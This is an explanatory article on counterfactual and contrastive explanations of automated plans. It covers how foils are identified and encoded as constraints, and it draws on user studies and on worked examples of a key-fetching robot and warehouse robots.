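# Counterfactual explanations that compare an agent's plan with alternative plans

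## What a comparison between plans claims

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a *planner* takes a description of a situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions, or *plan*, that leads from the situation to the goal. An *agent*, a robot or program that acts on its own, may carry out the plan or offer it to a person for approval. Either way, people may want to know the reasons for the plan. One way to explain it is to compare it with a different plan. For example, the explanation might be that a robot fetches a key first because the route that doesn't need the key takes longer.

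An explanation of this sort rests on a *counterfactual claim*, a statement of what would have happened if some part of the plan or the problem had been different. But "if the robot had not fetched the key" doesn't specify what the robot does instead, and what would have happened depends on that.

### Plans, costs and policies

A planner works on a *planning model*, a formal description of the part of the world that matters for the task. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, give a compact version of the standard definition. The model lists the facts that can be true or false, the actions, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that must be true at the end, which make up the goal. A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment. Every action has a cost, preconditions (what must hold before the agent can perform it) and effects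 (the facts it makes true or false). Performing action *a* in state *s* produces the state

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

The facts after an action are the current facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. A sequence of actions solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the goal holds at the end. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is *optimal* if no other plan for the same problem has a lower cost.

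Suppose a robot must collect a parcel. Its *proposed plan*, which the user may question, is to fetch a key (cost 2), unlock a door (1) and take the short corridor behind it (3), for a total cost of 6. Unlocking the door has the precondition that the robot holds the key, and fetching the key satisfies it. The robot could instead take a long corridor (9) or the stairs (12), neither of which requires a key. The proposed plan is optimal because it has the lowest total cost.

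Some agents follow a *policy* instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states the agent did not expect to reach, which matters when an action can have more than one outcome. Such cases are usually modeled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a numerical reward for each such step. If the lock jams one time in ten, unlocking leads to an open door with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot at a locked door with probability 0.1. Unlike a fixed list of actions, a policy includes an action for when the lock jams.

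### "Why A rather than B?"

Suppose a user asks why the robot's proposed plan includes fetching the key. According to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the question has a second half that the speaker usually leaves out. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, typically because they expected the other. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event that occurred the *fact* and the event that the questioner had in mind instead the *foil*. A *contrastive question* has the form "why A rather than B?", where B is the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies the idea to a vehicle that drives down road A. Someone who asks why it does so means "instead of another route", and the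 reason for the choice becomes clear if one supposes that the vehicle took the other route and arrived later.

Whether an answer is useful depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't switch on the air conditioning instead, because the heat would be a reason to do either. Similarly, if the robot's user asks why it fetched the key rather than taking the long corridor, "To reach the parcel" is true but doesn't explain the choice, because both plans reach the parcel. "Because the trip then costs 6 and the long corridor costs 9" does explain it.

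Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on Lipton's Difference Condition, a rule for answering contrastive questions. Under this rule, an explanation should cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil's failure to occur. This keeps explanations short. A program that labelled a picture "crow" need not mention beak and feathers when asked why it did not answer "magpie", since magpies have them too.

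Philosophers have disputed the idea that why-questions are contrastive. Miller reports an objection by Temple, who held that "why P rather than Q?" is only a request to explain "P and not Q". Lipton replied that such a request would call for a complete explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is far more than the questioner wants. Van Bouwel and Weber object that some why-questions have no foil, because people ask them out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes. This can also happen with plans. A user may have missed that the key opens the door, and then "to unlock the door" is a full answer that involves no second plan. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, allow for both cases. In a long plan the questioner may not see which later action depends on this one, while in a short plan the questioner is more likely to have an alternative action in mind. Why-questions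 about plans are therefore usually, but not always, contrastive, and a later survey of people's questions about plans supports this.

In planning, a foil is seldom a whole plan. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) call a foil partial when it fixes only one feature. For example, the question "why is action *a* not in the plan?" makes every plan that contains *a* a foil. Likewise, asking why the robot fetches the key rather than doing without it covers both the long corridor and the stairs. They say an explanation should let the user verify either that the planner's method would not produce the foil or that the foil is no better by the chosen criterion. Comparing the proposed plan with the stairs alone would fail that test, since the user could point out that the long corridor is better than the stairs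 by that criterion. For the comparison to settle the question, the *alternative plan*, which is the plan compared with the proposed one, must be the best of the plans that satisfy the foil.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

The terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" overlap, and usage varies. Amitai and colleagues treat counterfactual explanations as one form of contrastive explanation. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, group "why not?" and "what if?" questions together as contrastive. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* says that a contrastive explanation justifies why an output is not different, while a counterfactual one shows how it could be changed. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) also warns that the terms are not synonyms, although many writers use them interchangeably.

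Miller's distinction between counterfactuals and foils is the most useful one for plans. In the philosophy of causation, a counterfactual supposes that a cause was absent. A foil is an outcome that someone expected instead of the actual one. The locked door is one cause of the robot fetching the key, so "had the door been open, the robot would have left the key alone" is a counterfactual. In the question "Why fetch the key rather than take the long corridor?", taking the long corridor is the foil.

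Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap because answering a contrastive question about a plan usually means supposing the foil true and working out what follows. When the user asks about the long corridor, the answer is that the trip would have cost 9 if the robot had gone that way, which is a counterfactual claim. But each can occur without the other. Miller describes questions that contrast two things that both happened, such as why the robot fetched the key today but took the stairs yesterday. If the answer is that the key was missing yesterday, nobody has to imagine a plan. Conversely, a building manager may ask what the trip would cost with the door left open. The answer, 3, is counterfactual, although the manager never expected the robot to do anything else.

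### Three ways to remove an action

Suppose the user asks, "What if fetching the key were removed?" The question has at least three readings, each with its own correct answer.

*Deletion* removes the action and keeps the rest of the sequence. The robot goes to the door and tries to unlock it, but the precondition does not hold, so the plan fails. This shows what the rest of the plan needs from the deleted action, but not that the goal needs the key, since two routes do without one. Deletion must break any optimal plan in which every action has a positive cost, because if the remaining actions still reached the goal, they would form a lower-cost plan. Deletion can therefore show the user only where such a plan breaks. Keeping the remaining actions also makes less sense the further events drift from their original course. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) raises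 this problem for agents in uncertain surroundings, because a changed sequence can lead through different states, where the action originally observed may not be sensible.

*Replanning* forbids the action and has the planner search again for the cheapest plan. The robot now takes the long corridor at 9, and the ban costs

9 − 6 = 3.

If the planner finds an optimal plan both times, this difference can't be negative, because every plan that obeys the ban was also available before the ban. The difference measures how much the key helps in this problem, regardless of the robot's habits.

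In *continuation*, the agent skips the action and then follows its own policy. Suppose the robot's policy takes it to the door as usual and, after it tries the lock without a key, back and around by the long corridor. The trip to the door and back costs 2 and the long corridor costs 9, for a total of 11, which is 5 more than the proposed plan. Amitai and colleagues use this method in their program, COViz. It forces an agent to take an action other than the one it prefers, lets the agent follow its own policy for a set number of steps (seven in their study of simulated highway driving), and displays the two courses side by side. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, in which the user proposes one or more actions and the agent's policy supplies the rest. The survey calls the result a *counterfactual sequence*, a changed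 version of the agent's own sequence of states and actions.

The 11 cannot be lower than the 9 from replanning, because the robot's clumsy trip is one of the plans that avoid the key. The extra 2 comes from how this robot copes without the key and is not part of the key's value.

The figure the user needs depends on the decision they are making. Suppose a colleague wants to borrow the key for the day. If someone tells the robot beforehand, it can replan, and each trip costs 3 more. If nobody tells it and it falls back on its policy, each trip costs 5 more. A robot that can only execute a fixed list of actions will stop at the door and fail to deliver the parcel. "Without the key the trip costs 5 more" is therefore true only in the second case.

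### Changing the plan, the problem or the agent's input

In all three readings, only what the robot does differs, while the door stays locked and the corridors stay the same length. A comparison can also change the problem itself. Pozanco and colleagues reserve the term "counterfactual reasoning" for this kind of comparison, and sort the work on it by whether it changes the facts in the model, the actions, the starting state or the goal. For example, traffic authorities might consider how a new road would affect congestion, or the building manager might consider leaving the door open.

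Forbidding an action also produces a new planning problem, which can make the border look blurred. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, clarify it by defining a *constrained problem* as the original problem with the foil added as a further requirement. Every plan for the constrained problem must also be a plan for the original one. The robot could take the long corridor this afternoon, but it could not carry out the plan of cost 3 until somebody unlocked the door, so that plan does not solve the original problem.

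A third kind of change alters what the agent perceives but not the plan or the world. It comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes the definition by Wachter and colleagues that a program returned a certain output because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values, all else constant, it would have returned another output. For an agent with a policy, the variables describe the current state and the output is an action. One could give the robot a false reading that the locked door is open and watch the policy send it straight there without the key. This would show that the robot's choice depends on the door reading. It wouldn't evaluate any route, since a robot that acted on the false reading would be stopped by the locked door.

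### How planning research took up the comparison

Systems that accept a foil from the user existed before the survey that made the idea prominent. Miller notes that the explanation module of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, already let users ask why it had not done something. In planning, the demand for such systems came from practice. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, described the meetings where scientists and engineers planned the next day's work for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. The scientists worked out their goals during these meetings by looking at possible plans and objecting to parts of them, so they needed answers to questions such as what would happen if an activity moved to four in the afternoon.

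Smith sorted these questions by what it takes to answer them. The plan's causal structure explains why an activity is in the plan, by showing which later actions and goals depend on it. Answering a question about a delay seems to require changing the plan and simulating it to find out which parts still work. In his example, the delay would push back three other activities, so the rover could no longer photograph a certain rock in direct sunlight. Explaining why the plan uses one resource instead of another might require running the planner again with an added constraint, then comparing what the two plans achieve and how they differ in structure. Smith thus outlined both deletion and replanning five years before Miller's survey.

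Fox and colleagues turned the second half of this into a procedure. When a user asks why the planner did not do "something else (that I would have done)", their method follows the plan up to the disputed point, inserts the user's action and plans again from the resulting state. They recognized that the planner may just undo the inserted action. If the user has the robot walk to the door without the key, the lowest-cost plan from there is to walk back, fetch the key and continue as before, for a total cost of 2 + 6 = 8. This tells the user the cost of a detour but nothing about doing without the key. Forbidding the planner to return to the state where the user intervened does not solve the problem, since it can still rejoin the old plan a few steps later. In that case, Fox and colleagues propose to report the costs of both plans and let the user insert further actions one at a time, with an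 explanation after each.

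## Working out which alternative the user means

The procedure of Fox and colleagues starts from an action that the user supplies, but people who ask about a plan often supply less. Someone who asks "Why is it fetching the key?" points to a step that surprised them without saying what they expected instead. To compute an alternative plan, a planner needs a foil precise enough that any plan can be checked against it. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) treats understanding the user's question as a separate problem and mentions speech recognition, language processing and tracking of body movements as possible aids. These can capture the user's words and gestures, but it is harder to decide which plans would count as the user's alternative.

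### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. Each participant read detailed descriptions of three problems and watched an animation of a plan for each: a family of five crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They replayed each video until they had no new questions, and noted the moment that prompted each question and their reason for asking, if they had one. They asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" questions and five were "how" questions.

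The researchers sorted 151 of the "why" questions into seven types, each with its own kind of foil.

| Question | Number | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan use action A rather than not use it? | 75 | A plan without A |
| Why does the agent do A in this state rather than B? | 35 | B in place of A |
| Why does the plan not use A, rather than use it? | 17 | A plan with A |
| Why does A come before B rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | The opposite order |
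| Why does A happen outside a certain period rather than only within it? | 6 | A only within the period |
| Why does A happen at this time rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | A moved by at least that much |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period, rather than happen then? | 2 | A at least once within the period |

The remaining 17 were the "what" and "how" questions and six "why" questions about matters outside the plan, such as the animation software.

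Krarup and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of questions about plans are contrastive, but their figures support the narrower claim that people who know a problem well seem to ask "why" far more than "what" or "how". They tested the numbers of "why", "what" and "how" questions against an even split of 56 each. The test treats the questions as independent, although each participant wrote about 11 on average, but with 157 "why" questions the imbalance is hard to doubt. The test did not address whether a "why" question has a foil. The researchers counted all 157 as contrastive, including "Why am I still expecting the AI to make a human logical decision?"

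According to their appendix, they identified the foils by splitting each question into a fact and a contrast case, which was "sometimes implied". One participant asked why Son had swapped places with Fisherman in the boat, and added that Fisherman should have picked up Daughter. Because this participant stated the foil, the coders put the question in the group about one action rather than another. When a participant gave no alternative, the coders took the foil to be the negation of the fact. A bare "Why did the truck go back?" would therefore count among the 75 as "rather than not going back", whatever the participant had in mind. The appendix doesn't give the number of the 75 that came with a stated foil. Participants clearly named an action they had expected in 52 of the 168 questions (31%), made up of the 35 about one action rather than another and the 17 about a missing action.

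The instructions are a less serious worry. For the second and third videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which invites "why" questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the first video, where participants could ask anything, were also "why" questions. Familiarity with the problem probably matters more. Krarup and colleagues cite a study by Penney and colleagues in which people assessed an agent playing the computer game StarCraft. Over 70% of the questions in that study were "what" questions, mostly about information that was hidden from the participants in the game.

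Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether people want to ask about a particular alternative. In *RADAR-X*, 35 students chose a plan for a delivery problem and then saw a different plan that the program suggested. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the program had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested its plan as opposed to all others. Most preferred the general question even though all 32 could have used the plan they had just chosen as a specific foil. The students could choose only between these two questions and had no stake in the deliveries. Valmeekam and colleagues expect experts with strong preferences to raise explicit foils more often. Until someone tests that, a program that explains plans should accept explicit foils but not require them.

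### Stated foils can still be ambiguous

Suppose the user does name an alternative: "Why unlock the door rather than take the long corridor?" One reading keeps the plan as it is up to the disputed step. The robot has then already fetched the key at a cost of 2. If fetching it brings the robot back to where it started, the long corridor still costs 9, for a total of

2 + 9 = 11,

which is 5 more than the proposed plan. On the other reading, the user wants the long corridor instead of the door and doesn't mind what happens before it. The robot then has no reason to fetch the key, and the trip costs 9, or 3 more than the proposed plan.

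Krarup and colleagues use the first reading for questions about why a plan has one action rather than another. They acknowledge that the early steps may be inefficient because the planner chose them to support different actions. If position doesn't matter, the user can forbid one action and require the other in separate steps. The choice of reading can determine whether any alternative plan exists. In their warehouse example, two robots move pallets between shelves, and a robot must set up a shelf before anyone can unload a pallet there. The user asks why one robot, Tom, sets up a shelf at a certain moment rather than loading a pallet. If Tom loads the pallet at that moment, both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. Neither robot can set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, so they can never finish. If Tom only has to load that pallet at some point, there is a plan that takes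 23.5 minutes, compared with 20 for the proposed plan.

A request to include an action also leaves the action's purpose unspecified. The proposed plan sets up two shelves. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up a third, the planner can comply by having Tom set it up and then carry on as before, even though the extra shelf plays no part in the deliveries. This plan satisfies the foil as worded, but a user who thought the shelf would help learns only how much worse a pointless detour makes the plan. Krarup and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that users want the suggested action to contribute to the goal, and they develop a stricter version of the request that requires this. They also doubt that the assumption always holds, since a user might be checking whether the plan has room for an extra task that the goal doesn't mention.

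Sometimes the user objects to an action only when it is used for a particular purpose. The question "Why use A rather than B to achieve P?" doesn't rule out using A for other purposes. If the robot also needed the key to lock the parcel away afterwards, banning it from ever fetching the key would interfere with that second job, which the user never questioned. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* reported in 2019 that planning had no good language for expressing such restrictions, and Krarup and colleagues still listed them as future work two years later.

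Other questions can't be expressed in the vocabulary of the planning model. For example, a user may ask why a pallet took so long to get from one shelf to another, when the model has no term for the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues suggest that the user can approach such a foil by asking a series of questions, each bringing the two actions closer together in time. This also suits users who can't say in advance how long is too long but can tell when they see the plans.

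### Reconstructing a foil the user leaves out

When the user gives no foil, the question still offers some clues, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses to select reasons. A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent is a program that explicitly represents its beliefs, its goals and the courses of action it has adopted. It typically chooses among predefined ways of reaching a goal. These form a tree in which goals branch into smaller goals and finally into actions, and at some branches the agent must choose one option. Each explanation is a set of reasons taken from this tree, and each reason is a desire, a belief or a *valuing* (a preference for one option over another).

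In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can also get decent coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. On this occasion both cards are available, the agent has money and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six reasons:

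- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks "Why did you get your own card instead of your colleague's?", most of these reasons become irrelevant. The agent could have got kitchen coffee with either card, and that whole branch of the tree requires a staff card to be available. Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop explain where the agent went for coffee, which the user has not questioned. The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card to the colleague's. Winikoff's method finds them by dropping goals and conditions that apply to both the action and the foil and keeping those at the point where the two paths divide.

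The method also considers where the questioned action comes in the plan. Winikoff argues, from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, that asking about an action implies that it is the earliest one the user did not expect. The answer can then leave out the conditions that made earlier actions possible. For example, asking why the robot unlocked the door would imply that the user accepted its fetching the key. This is a sensible default, but people may also ask about the step they noticed most. Suppose the user was watching the door and never thought about the key. Comparing the robot's plan with one that still fetches the key but doesn't unlock the door gives an extra cost of 5, while the extra cost of a plan that skips both steps is 3.

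If the user gives no foil, Winikoff's program considers every valid one, meaning every action that the agent didn't do but could have done instead of the questioned one. To avoid searching through every possible course of events, the program looks for a shared choice point above the two actions and checks that each could be the first step of its option. It then includes any reason that is relevant to at least one of these foils. This is safe, but it can make the explanation as long as it would be without a contrast. In the coffee example, going to the shop is also a valid foil for getting the card, and explaining why the agent didn't go there means including all six reasons again.

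Explanations are much shorter when the foil is known. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. When full explanations had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed about the same, however long the full ones were.

A short explanation based on the wrong alternative may omit what the user wanted to know. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with flipping the pancake by throwing it, so it mentioned only that the robot had a spatula. It left out that the first side was ready, which would matter to someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff suggests that they may never have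 considered throwing the pancake. He recommends making sure that the alternative matches the user's expectation, for example by having the user state it.

### Foils as hints of preferences

A foil may also contain information that the planner lacks. In the worked example for RADAR-X, a fire chief uses the program to plan the response to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief can enter a foil as a set of actions with an order among them, and any plan that contains those actions in that order satisfies it. The chief asks for small engines, big engines, a social media post and a press briefing, while the suggested plan has only the small engines and the briefing. No plan can contain all four. Deploying the small engines rules out the big ones, and the social media post rules out a separate briefing because the press will pick up the news from the post.

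Valmeekam and colleagues hypothesize that such a foil reveals preferences the user never entered, and they give the program three ways to act on it. One is to find a plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible. In the fire example, this plan keeps two of the foil's four actions, the small engines and the briefing, but the original plan already had both, so the chief gets neither of the missing actions. Counting actions treats them all as equally important, so the planner may keep the ones the user cares about less, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out.

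In the other two ways, the program asks the chief to choose. It can show each set of conflicting actions, here the two kinds of engine and then the post and the briefing, and have the chief drop one from each. Or it can list the largest combinations that are possible, here four pairs, and have the chief pick one. Both require searching through subsets of the foil, and the number of subsets doubles with every action added. For these four actions, either search took about 30 seconds.

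Reading a foil as a preference can be a mistake, however. The chief didn't know about either conflict, so the foil came partly from a false belief about what was possible. Similarly, a user who asks for the long corridor may think that its cost is only 5, and will probably drop the idea on hearing that it is 9. Or the user may want to keep the robot away from a meeting next to the short corridor, and may accept the extra cost of 3. The program can't tell which from the foil alone, so it has to give the cost and see whether the user still wants the change.

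### Asking, guessing or offering a choice

Suppose the user asks only "Why does the robot fetch the key?" but is thinking of the stairs as the alternative. If the program takes the foil to be any plan without the key, it will answer that the best such plan, the long corridor, has a cost of 9 rather than 6. This is true, but the user wanted to know about the stairs, which have a cost of 12. If the program instead assumes the stairs when the user is thinking of the long corridor, it will answer that fetching the key saves 6. This is true of the stairs, but the user will think it applies to the long corridor, where the saving is 3. Someone deciding whether to lend the key to a colleague would then think that lending it adds twice as much to the plan's cost as it does.

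The narrow guess is more harmful here. Every plan in a broad group costs at least as much as the group's best plan, so "at least 3 more" holds for every route without the key, including the stairs, while "six more" holds only for the stairs. A program that has to guess should therefore prefer the broader foil and name the alternative in its answer. The user can notice a misunderstanding from "Without the key, the best route is the long corridor, at 9", but not from "because it is cheaper". Even a broad guess fails if the user had in mind a plan outside the group, such as having a colleague open the door.

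Asking the user which alternative they mean avoids guessing but takes them some effort. In Krarup and colleagues' interface, the user chooses one of the seven question types and fills in the actions. RADAR-X has similar menus and also accepts spoken questions, provided they follow a set pattern and use the full names of the actions. It then displays the question it recognized and waits for confirmation before changing the plan.

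Letting users ask questions in their own words doesn't remove the difficulty, because some users don't know what to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate between a user's words and formal questions. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions, asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than the designers had intended. The designers' remedy is a component that suggests a set number of relevant questions at each step. For the robot, the suggestions might be "Why not the long corridor?", "Why not the stairs?" and "What is the key for?" A user with no foil in mind can pick the last one, which the program can answer without computing a second plan.

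## Adding or removing an action and planning again

When the user has an alternative in mind, the program can produce a second plan for comparison by adding that alternative, the foil, to the planning problem as a requirement and running the planner again. Krarup and colleagues call this *model restriction*, because each added requirement leaves fewer acceptable plans. The user then sees both plans and can ask about either.

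### From the question to a second plan

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* proposes to build the explanation program as a wrapper around a planner that the user already has. It works in six steps:

1. The program takes in the planning problem, the proposed plan and the user's question.
2. It translates the question into a constraint and adds this to the problem, which gives the constrained problem.
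3. The user's own planner solves the constrained problem.
4. The program checks the new plan against the original problem.
5. It displays both plans with their costs and highlights the actions that differ.
6. The user stops, or asks a further question about the original problem or about any constrained problem so far.

For example, if the constraint forbids the robot to fetch the key, the check confirms that the robot could take the long corridor in the building as originally described. The user then sees both routes and their costs, 6 and 9.

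The method leaves the planner and the original model unchanged for a practical reason. Companies use planners in safety-critical work such as oil-well drilling, where someone has to authorise each plan and answer for the result. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* argues that these people will accept explanations only from the model they have verified and trust. Strictly speaking, the constrained problem is a different model, so in the fourth step a separate program called VAL checks whether every action in the new plan is possible under the original rules and whether the plan reaches the goal.

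The wrapper can use any planner that reads the same modelling language, but it has no access to the planner's internal workings. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't answer questions about the planning process itself. For example, comparing plans can show that taking the long corridor adds 3 to the plan's cost, but not why the planner's search found the key first.

### What the constrained problem has to preserve

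Call the original problem Π and the foil φ, where φ is a condition that a plan either satisfies or doesn't. Krarup and colleagues write the constrained problem as Π × φ and require that every plan for it is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ:

plans(Π × φ) ⊆ {π : π is a plan for Π, and π satisfies φ}

If φ is "the robot does not fetch the key", the set on the right contains the plan that uses the long corridor and the plan that uses the stairs. It does not contain a plan in which the robot walks through the locked door, so the definition rules out answers that depend on something the robot can't do.

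However, the definition allows a constrained problem to lose plans that satisfy the foil. A version that kept the stairs and dropped the long corridor would meet the definition, and the user would be told that doing without the key costs 12. The cost difference means what the user thinks it means only if the constrained problem keeps at least one of the cheapest plans that satisfy the foil. The safest way to ensure this is to keep every plan that satisfies the foil, so that the problem's plans are exactly those plans. The standard methods for adding and removing an action do this. The method for replacing an action at a given point does not, because it rejects every plan that starts differently from the proposed one.

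VAL checks the new plan against the original problem, which does not contain the foil. It can therefore confirm that it is a plan for Π, but not that it satisfies φ, which the definition also requires. A program can usually check φ separately by scanning the list of actions.

### Encoding the constraint

A planner takes facts, actions, a starting state and a goal as input, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It has no setting for requiring a plan to contain a particular action, so the program has to express that constraint through these inputs. Krarup and colleagues do this by adding facts that record what the agent has done.

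For *inclusion* of an action *a*, they introduce a fact done(*a*), which is false at the start. The action makes it true, and the goal G now requires it:

ADD′(a) = ADD(a) ∪ {done(a)}

G′ = G ∪ {done(a)}

No other action can make done(*a*) true, so every plan for the new problem contains *a*.

For *removal*, they introduce a fact unused(*a*), which is true in the starting state I. The action deletes it, and the goal requires it to be true at the end:

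I′ = I ∪ {unused(a)}

DEL′(a) = DEL(a) ∪ {unused(a)}

G′ = G ∪ {unused(a)}

Nothing can restore the fact once it is gone, so a plan that contains *a* can never reach the new goal. The extra fact bans only one combination of robot, pallet and shelf, whereas deleting the action from the model would stop every robot from loading anything, because a PDDL model describes an action such as loading only once, with parameters for the robot, the pallet and the shelf.

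Their warehouse example shows what these encodings produce. Six shelves stand in a ring, and only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. Pallet 1 must go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Setting up a shelf takes 1 minute, loading a pallet 2 minutes and unloading it 1.5. The cost of a plan is the time it takes. The journal version of the paper, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), lists the proposed plan, which takes 20.003 minutes. (The thousandths come from tiny gaps between actions that could interfere with each other.) Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then drives on to shelf 2. Jerry carries pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. Jerry never waits, and its actions add up to

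2 + 5 + 1 + 3 + 1.5 + 2 + 4 + 1.5 = 20.

Krarup and colleagues then put several requests to the planner:

| Request | Resulting plan | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tom sets up the shelves, and Jerry delivers both pallets | 20.003 |
| Tom must not drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | Tom delivers pallet 2, and Jerry waits before delivering pallet 1 | 23.502 |
| Tom must load pallet 2 at shelf 6 | The same | 23.502 |
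| Tom must set up shelf 4 | As proposed, after a detour by Tom to shelf 4 | 23.004 |
| Jerry must deliver pallet 2 before pallet 1 | Jerry delivers pallet 2, then Tom delivers pallet 1 | 27.503 |
| Tom must set up shelf 1 at least 8 minutes later | Tom stands at shelf 1 and keeps Jerry out | 27.501 |

The first two requests lead to the same alternative plan, but the user's question determines which part of it matters for the explanation. A user might ask why Tom drives to shelf 2 when both shelves are ready. Tom has to move because Jerry can't bring pallet 2 to shelf 1 while Tom is standing there. Another user might ask why Tom doesn't load pallet 2, even though it was right next to the pallet. If Tom makes that delivery, it has to go back to shelf 6, and Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 minutes until shelf 6 is free.

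*Replacement* at a given point uses the procedure of Fox and colleagues: the program keeps the actions before the questioned action aᵢ, inserts the user's action *b* and plans again from the resulting state. If the new actions are a′₁, …, a′ₘ, the alternative plan is

⟨a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, b, a′₁, …, a′ₘ⟩

If other actions are still in progress when *b* ends, the new problem has to include their outcomes as scheduled events. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, for example, the user asks why Tom, having prepared shelf 6 and being about to leave for shelf 1, doesn't pick up the pallet there. When Tom finishes loading, Jerry is still about a minute away from shelf 4, so the new problem includes Jerry's arrival as a scheduled event. The resulting plan takes 23.504 minutes. If the user makes the same request one action earlier, before Tom has prepared shelf 6, it leads to the dead end described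 above, with both robots stuck holding pallets.

The program handles requests about order and time by adding preconditions. To make *a* come before *b*, it gives *b* a precondition that only *a* can satisfy. To confine an action to a period, it adds a precondition that is true only during that period. These constraints restrict only when an action happens, so the planner can often satisfy them by leaving the action out. When the user asks for Jerry to deliver pallet 2 before pallet 1, the planner assigns pallet 1 to Tom, so Jerry never delivers it. To see Jerry make both deliveries, the user has to add an inclusion request.

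### Suggested actions that serve no purpose

The plan with shelf 4 takes three minutes longer than the proposed one because Tom spends a minute driving there, a minute setting up the shelf and a minute driving back, while Jerry waits to pass. Nobody puts a pallet on shelf 4. The request to have Tom load pallet 2 could easily have led to a similarly pointless action. In the 23.504-minute plan, Tom loads the pallet, puts it straight back down and leaves Jerry to deliver it. That plan also satisfies "Tom must load pallet 2". A planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses the useful one, in which Tom makes the delivery, only because it is 0.002 minutes (about a tenth of a second) shorter.

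Krarup and colleagues' stricter form of inclusion requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. To enforce this, the constrained problem adds a marked copy of each fact. The suggested action makes both the ordinary and marked copies of its effects true. Any other action that uses a marked fact as a precondition also makes the marked copies of its own effects true. At least one goal fact must be true in its marked form, so any plan for the constrained problem contains a chain of actions from the suggested action to a goal, in which each action supplies a fact that the next one uses.

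With this encoding, the plan that includes shelf 4 takes 29.003 minutes. Tom sets up shelf 4, drives to shelf 3, loads pallet 1 and brings it back to shelf 4. Tom then unloads the pallet, immediately reloads it and takes it to shelf 6. The chain from set-up to delivery is complete, because Tom can't unload the pallet at shelf 4 without setting up the shelf, can't reload it without unloading it, and can't deliver it without reloading it. But Krarup and colleagues point out that the plan would still work if the set-up, unloading and reloading were all deleted together.

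Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, had distinguished several standards for deciding whether an action belongs in a plan. Three of them apply here:

- An action is *backward justified* if it supplies a fact needed for the goal or for another backward-justified action.
- An action is *well-justified* if removing it alone would make the plan fail.
- A plan is *perfectly justified* if removing any group of actions would make it fail.

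Setting up shelf 4 in the 23.004-minute plan fails even the weakest standard, because nothing uses the shelf. In the 29.003-minute plan, setting up the shelf is well-justified, but the plan as a whole is not perfectly justified. Fink and Yang's example has the same structure. Someone fills a cup with water, empties it, fills it again and puts it in the microwave. If they skip only the emptying, they can't fill the cup again, and if they skip only the second filling, the cup goes into the microwave empty, but they could skip both steps together.

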